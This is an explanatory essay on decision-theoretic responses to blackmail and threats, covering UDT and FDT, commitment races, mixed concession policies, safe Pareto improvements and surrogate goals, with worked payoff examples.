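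Suppose the Baron and the Countess both follow UDT. He starts out believing that 95 percent of people in her position would pay, so a policy of blackmail is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to him. She starts out believing that every Baron would threaten a payer but only 5 percent would threaten a refuser, so she expects to lose 5 with a policy of refusing and 10 with a policy of paying. He therefore threatens, she refuses, and each loses 100, even though both chose correctly by UDT's standard.

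The Baron and the Countess would benefit from learning more about each other before choosing. But if the Countess would pay on learning that the Baron had committed himself, he has a reason to commit himself and let her find out. If she ignores what she learns, she keeps her bargaining position but gains nothing from the information. She could try to use some facts and disregard others, but the Baron could exploit the way she sorts them. Nobody has given a general rule for which facts an agent can safely use. FDT has the same difficulty, since both sides can reason that the other's choice depends on their own.

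Conditional commitments don't remove the difficulty either. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two artificial agents that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a disputed resource. Verification takes time, so both bind their successors before either can check what the other has done. Each could have added a clause withdrawing its demand if the other's was incompatible. But an opponent who expected such a clause could safely demand more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

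The 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposed scheme would keep a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

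### Threats that are meant for other people

A threatener can have a good reason to punish refusers even if she knows exactly who they are. Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* gives plea bargaining in the United States as a case. In his account, prosecutors pile up charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one and spare everybody a trial. To keep the threat believable, they occasionally have to take someone who refuses to court and obtain a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never accept such an offer isn't protected, because he has made himself a suitable example.

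Suppose Alice threatens 100 people in one town with her button. Five refuse, and the other 95 will pay if they see her punish all five, but not otherwise. Pressing the button five times costs her $2,500 and brings in $95,000. She gains by pressing it when the time comes, so she doesn't need to bind herself in advance. The five lose $10,000 each, and their known policy of refusing has not protected them.

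If everyone followed UDT, Armstrong says, everyone would refuse blackmail and nobody would attempt it. UDT followers would also be safe if everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, because people who were going to pay would see that punishing a UDT follower had no bearing on their own cases. Since neither condition holds, he concludes that even a perfect follower of UDT must sometimes give in to blackmail.

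One reader of his post suggested that followers of UDT could reliably identify themselves to the threatener. Another replied that this isn't enough, because if she spares them, the others may think she will spare anyone who refuses. She also has to convince the others that she can tell UDT followers from other refusers. A refuser's safety therefore depends partly on the beliefs of people who neither make the threat nor refuse it.

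Another reader compared a prosecutor to a short computer script that punishes people reasonably if they plead guilty and as harshly as possible if they don't, whatever they have signalled beforehand. The reply was that prosecutors follow this script because it works, and it works only while most people plead guilty. A reader who had seen estimates that over 90 percent of cases end in a plea bargain pointed out that the courts could not cope if most defendants insisted on a trial. But each defendant does best by taking the deal while the others insist on a trial, which makes a boycott hard to organise.

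The number of refusers needed to make threats unprofitable depends on what the threatener loses by punishing them. Alice's scheme in the town stops being profitable only when 67 of the 100 people refuse. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail sent letters to 1,000 people, one refusal would be enough, because publishing that person's secret would cost her $1,000,000 and the other 999 would pay only $999,000 in total. A follower of FDT should count the people who will make the same decision as he does because they reason the same way. He should refuse if there are enough of them to make the threats unprofitable and the threatener can foresee this. In Alice's town, he should pay if there are only five of them. One reader proposed that a threatened group should instead reward whichever member would lose least by refusing, which would help if the members could find each other and agree on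 the reward.

### Giving in some of the time

A victim can refuse some of the time instead of always paying or always refusing. Yudkowsky suggested such a policy in a work of fiction, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair, but the first offers him $4 and keeps $6. If the second player accepts slightly less than five sixths of the time, the first expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to make the fair offer. The second player still gets $4 most of the time, whereas he would get nothing if he rejected every offer below $5.

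The same method works for threats. Take a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and both get 0 if both swerve. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each of them, and suppose that this is the fair deal. One driver instead commits herself to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *p*, she can expect

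5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100.

Her average payoff is less than the 2 she would have had from the coin as long as he swerves less than about 97.1 percent of the time. If he swerves 97 percent of the time, she gets 1.85 on average. He gets an average of −0.97 − 3 = −3.97, compared with −1 if he always swerved and −100 if he never did.

He accepts the extra loss of 2.97 because his policy can deter her from committing herself. If she knows that he always swerves, she will commit herself and he will get −1, but if she knows that he swerves only 97 percent of the time, she will prefer the coin and he will get 2. Suppose a proportion *u* of drivers would go straight regardless. His policy is then worth 2(1 − *u*) − 3.97*u*, which is better than −1 as long as *u* is below about 50 percent. Never swerving is better than −1 only if *u* is below about 3 percent. Giving in most of the time therefore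 protects him almost as well as defiance does, and he loses far less when he meets someone who can't be deterred.

In blackmail, the threatener gets 0 if she leaves the victim alone, so to deter her he has to keep her expected gain from a threat below 0. The table shows the highest chance of paying that does this, and the victim's average loss if he is threatened anyway. The last two columns show how often threateners would have to threaten him despite his policy before he would have done better by paying, even though they would then always threaten him.

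| Case | He must pay less often than | Average loss once threatened | Break-even if he pays that often | Break-even if he never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | about $2,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Baron and Countess | 90.9% | about 18 | 55% | 10% |
| Alice and Bob | 33.3% | about $7,000 | 14% | 10% |

The method helps most when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener far more than success would benefit her. In the Mechanical Blackmail, a victim who refuses only about one time in a thousand makes the threat unprofitable, and a letter sent by mistake costs him $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. This greatly weakens Schwarz's complaint that it is insane to accept ruin to save a small sum, but doesn't fully answer it, because a victim whose random number tells him to refuse must still do so and lose $999,000 more than if he had paid. Bob gains much less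 from the method, since pressing the button hurts Alice so little that he would have to refuse two times out of three.

The victim also needs to know the threatener's payoffs. Supporters of the method say that a victim who knows nothing about them should refuse, or give in so rarely that the threat can't be worth making. The threatener also has to know the victim's policy before she commits herself. If she expected him to give in every time and has already thrown out her steering wheel, she gets 1.85 and he gets −3.97, even though she would have preferred the coin.

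Disagreement about fairness makes the method more wasteful but not useless. Suppose the first player in the ultimatum game honestly believes he deserves $6. He keeps offering $4, and the second player rejects one offer in six. On average the first player gets $5 and the second gets $3.33, so they waste about $1.67 of the $10. If the first player believes he deserves $9, the second player rejects nearly half of his offers. The second player could reduce the waste by moving his idea of fairness closer to the first player's after each rejection, but then the first player would have a reason to exaggerate what he thinks he deserves.

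### Safe Pareto improvements

Since no policy deters everyone, some researchers look for ways to make failed threats less harmful without changing who gives in. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the main idea, the safe Pareto improvement, in 2022. It is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off, however the people involved would have behaved without it. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve won't agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, because each thinks he would do worse that way. They can both accept a safe Pareto improvement because it doesn't require them to agree about who would have won.

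In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving is better for the second player than conceding, whatever the first does, so he would never concede. But conceding yields 8 in total, more than any other outcome, and the players can use it if they agree to share the proceeds.

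The two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal what they wrote, and then do what a prior contract prescribes for that pair of words. If the first player wrote "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both wrote "dare", a random device determines whether they really crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

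| What they choose | Original game | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The contract makes a crash milder without making players more willing to risk it, because it shrinks the rewards of daring in the same proportion. Every payoff in the last column is half of the original plus 2.5. In the original game, a player who dares gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. Under the contract, he gains 1 or loses 5. In both cases, daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six, so the contract doesn't change who dares or who wins.

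The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse for them than some other option, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the scale of the payoffs. The contract must also be enforceable. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, the players left the game to representatives and agreed to give them altered goals, so each player had to be able to verify the actual goals of the other's representative. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, replace this with promises about behaviour that an outsider, such as a court, can check afterwards. Their 2026 paper adds side payments and contracts with outside investors. With such investors, safe improvements exist in almost every game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In the paper's randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements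 much more often than the old ones.

Another approach keeps the original demands and changes only what happens when they clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, each player submits a program that can take the other's program into account. The programs first compute their default actions. If these would result in conflict, each program proposes a less harmful outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. DiGiovanni's research agenda gives an example in which two sides fail to agree and then honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

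People may still have reasons not to take part, even if everyone would be better off than before. Someone who knows that a failed negotiation will end in a simulated war may demand more than he otherwise would. DiGiovanni therefore suggests joining only with people whose demands don't depend on whether one joins. The two sides may also favour different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem in a milder form. The paper of 2024 gives conditions under which each side wants to take part, and under which neither loses more than it would have by conceding everything. According to DiGiovanni, these results assume that the players commit simultaneously, that they don't expect non-participants to bargain harder against participants, and that they can verify how each other's programs would have responded to other programs. It is still an open question how far the results hold without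 these assumptions.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann's surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld suggested surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann first published the idea in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who fears that someone will threaten to kill her. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist now threatens to make the sphere unless she pays him. She may pay as often as she would have paid to save her life, but if she refuses, he only makes a harmless sphere.

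The Countess could do something similar. Suppose the Baron owns a portrait that is worth 99 to him and means nothing to her. She makes herself dread its destruction exactly as much as she dreads exposure. He can now get the same payment by threatening to burn the portrait, and he prefers this threat because he would lose 99 instead of 100 if she refused and he carried it out. By her original standards, she would then lose nothing by refusing, instead of 100.

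Baumann sets out several conditions for this to work. The new goal should not interfere with ordinary life, so he chose something that never occurs naturally. The threatener must not be able to attack both goals with a single act, so "prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate for staying alive. The threatener might still threaten both goals separately to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore suggests making the dread grow with the size of the sphere, so that the threatener can raise the stakes by making a bigger one instead.

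The threatener must also believe that the victim has changed. Once the Countess dreads the burning of the portrait, she has a reason to hide it, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. If the Baron thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten to reveal the affair as before, and she will be no worse off than if she had never tried.

The hardest condition to meet is that the new threat should be about as attractive to make as the old one. If the portrait were worth only 5 to the Baron, blackmail would be profitable for him whenever the chance that she pays was above one third, compared with 91 percent before. She would save her reputation but attract many more demands for money. If the portrait were worth 150 to him, he would go on threatening exposure. Baumann adds that if a change makes threats less profitable, threateners may have a reason to punish it by harming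 what the victim originally cared about. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he identifies private information as a main obstacle, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

People can't easily make themselves dread platinum spheres, and they may not need to. Baumann points out that a follower of UDT could adopt a policy of treating threats against the surrogate as seriously as real ones. DiGiovanni likewise requires only that the victim be as likely to give in to one kind of threat as to the other. But the order in which the victim makes these commitments may matter. If the Countess first decides how stubborn to be, knowing that if she refuses she will lose only a portrait she never liked, she may refuse more often than she would have with her reputation at stake. The Baron would then have a reason to ignore the portrait and threaten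 her reputation.

A surrogate goal also gives no protection against someone who wants the original harm for its own sake. The Baron who enjoys scandal gets 105 from exposing the affair and nothing from burning his own portrait, so he has no reason to accept the substitute.
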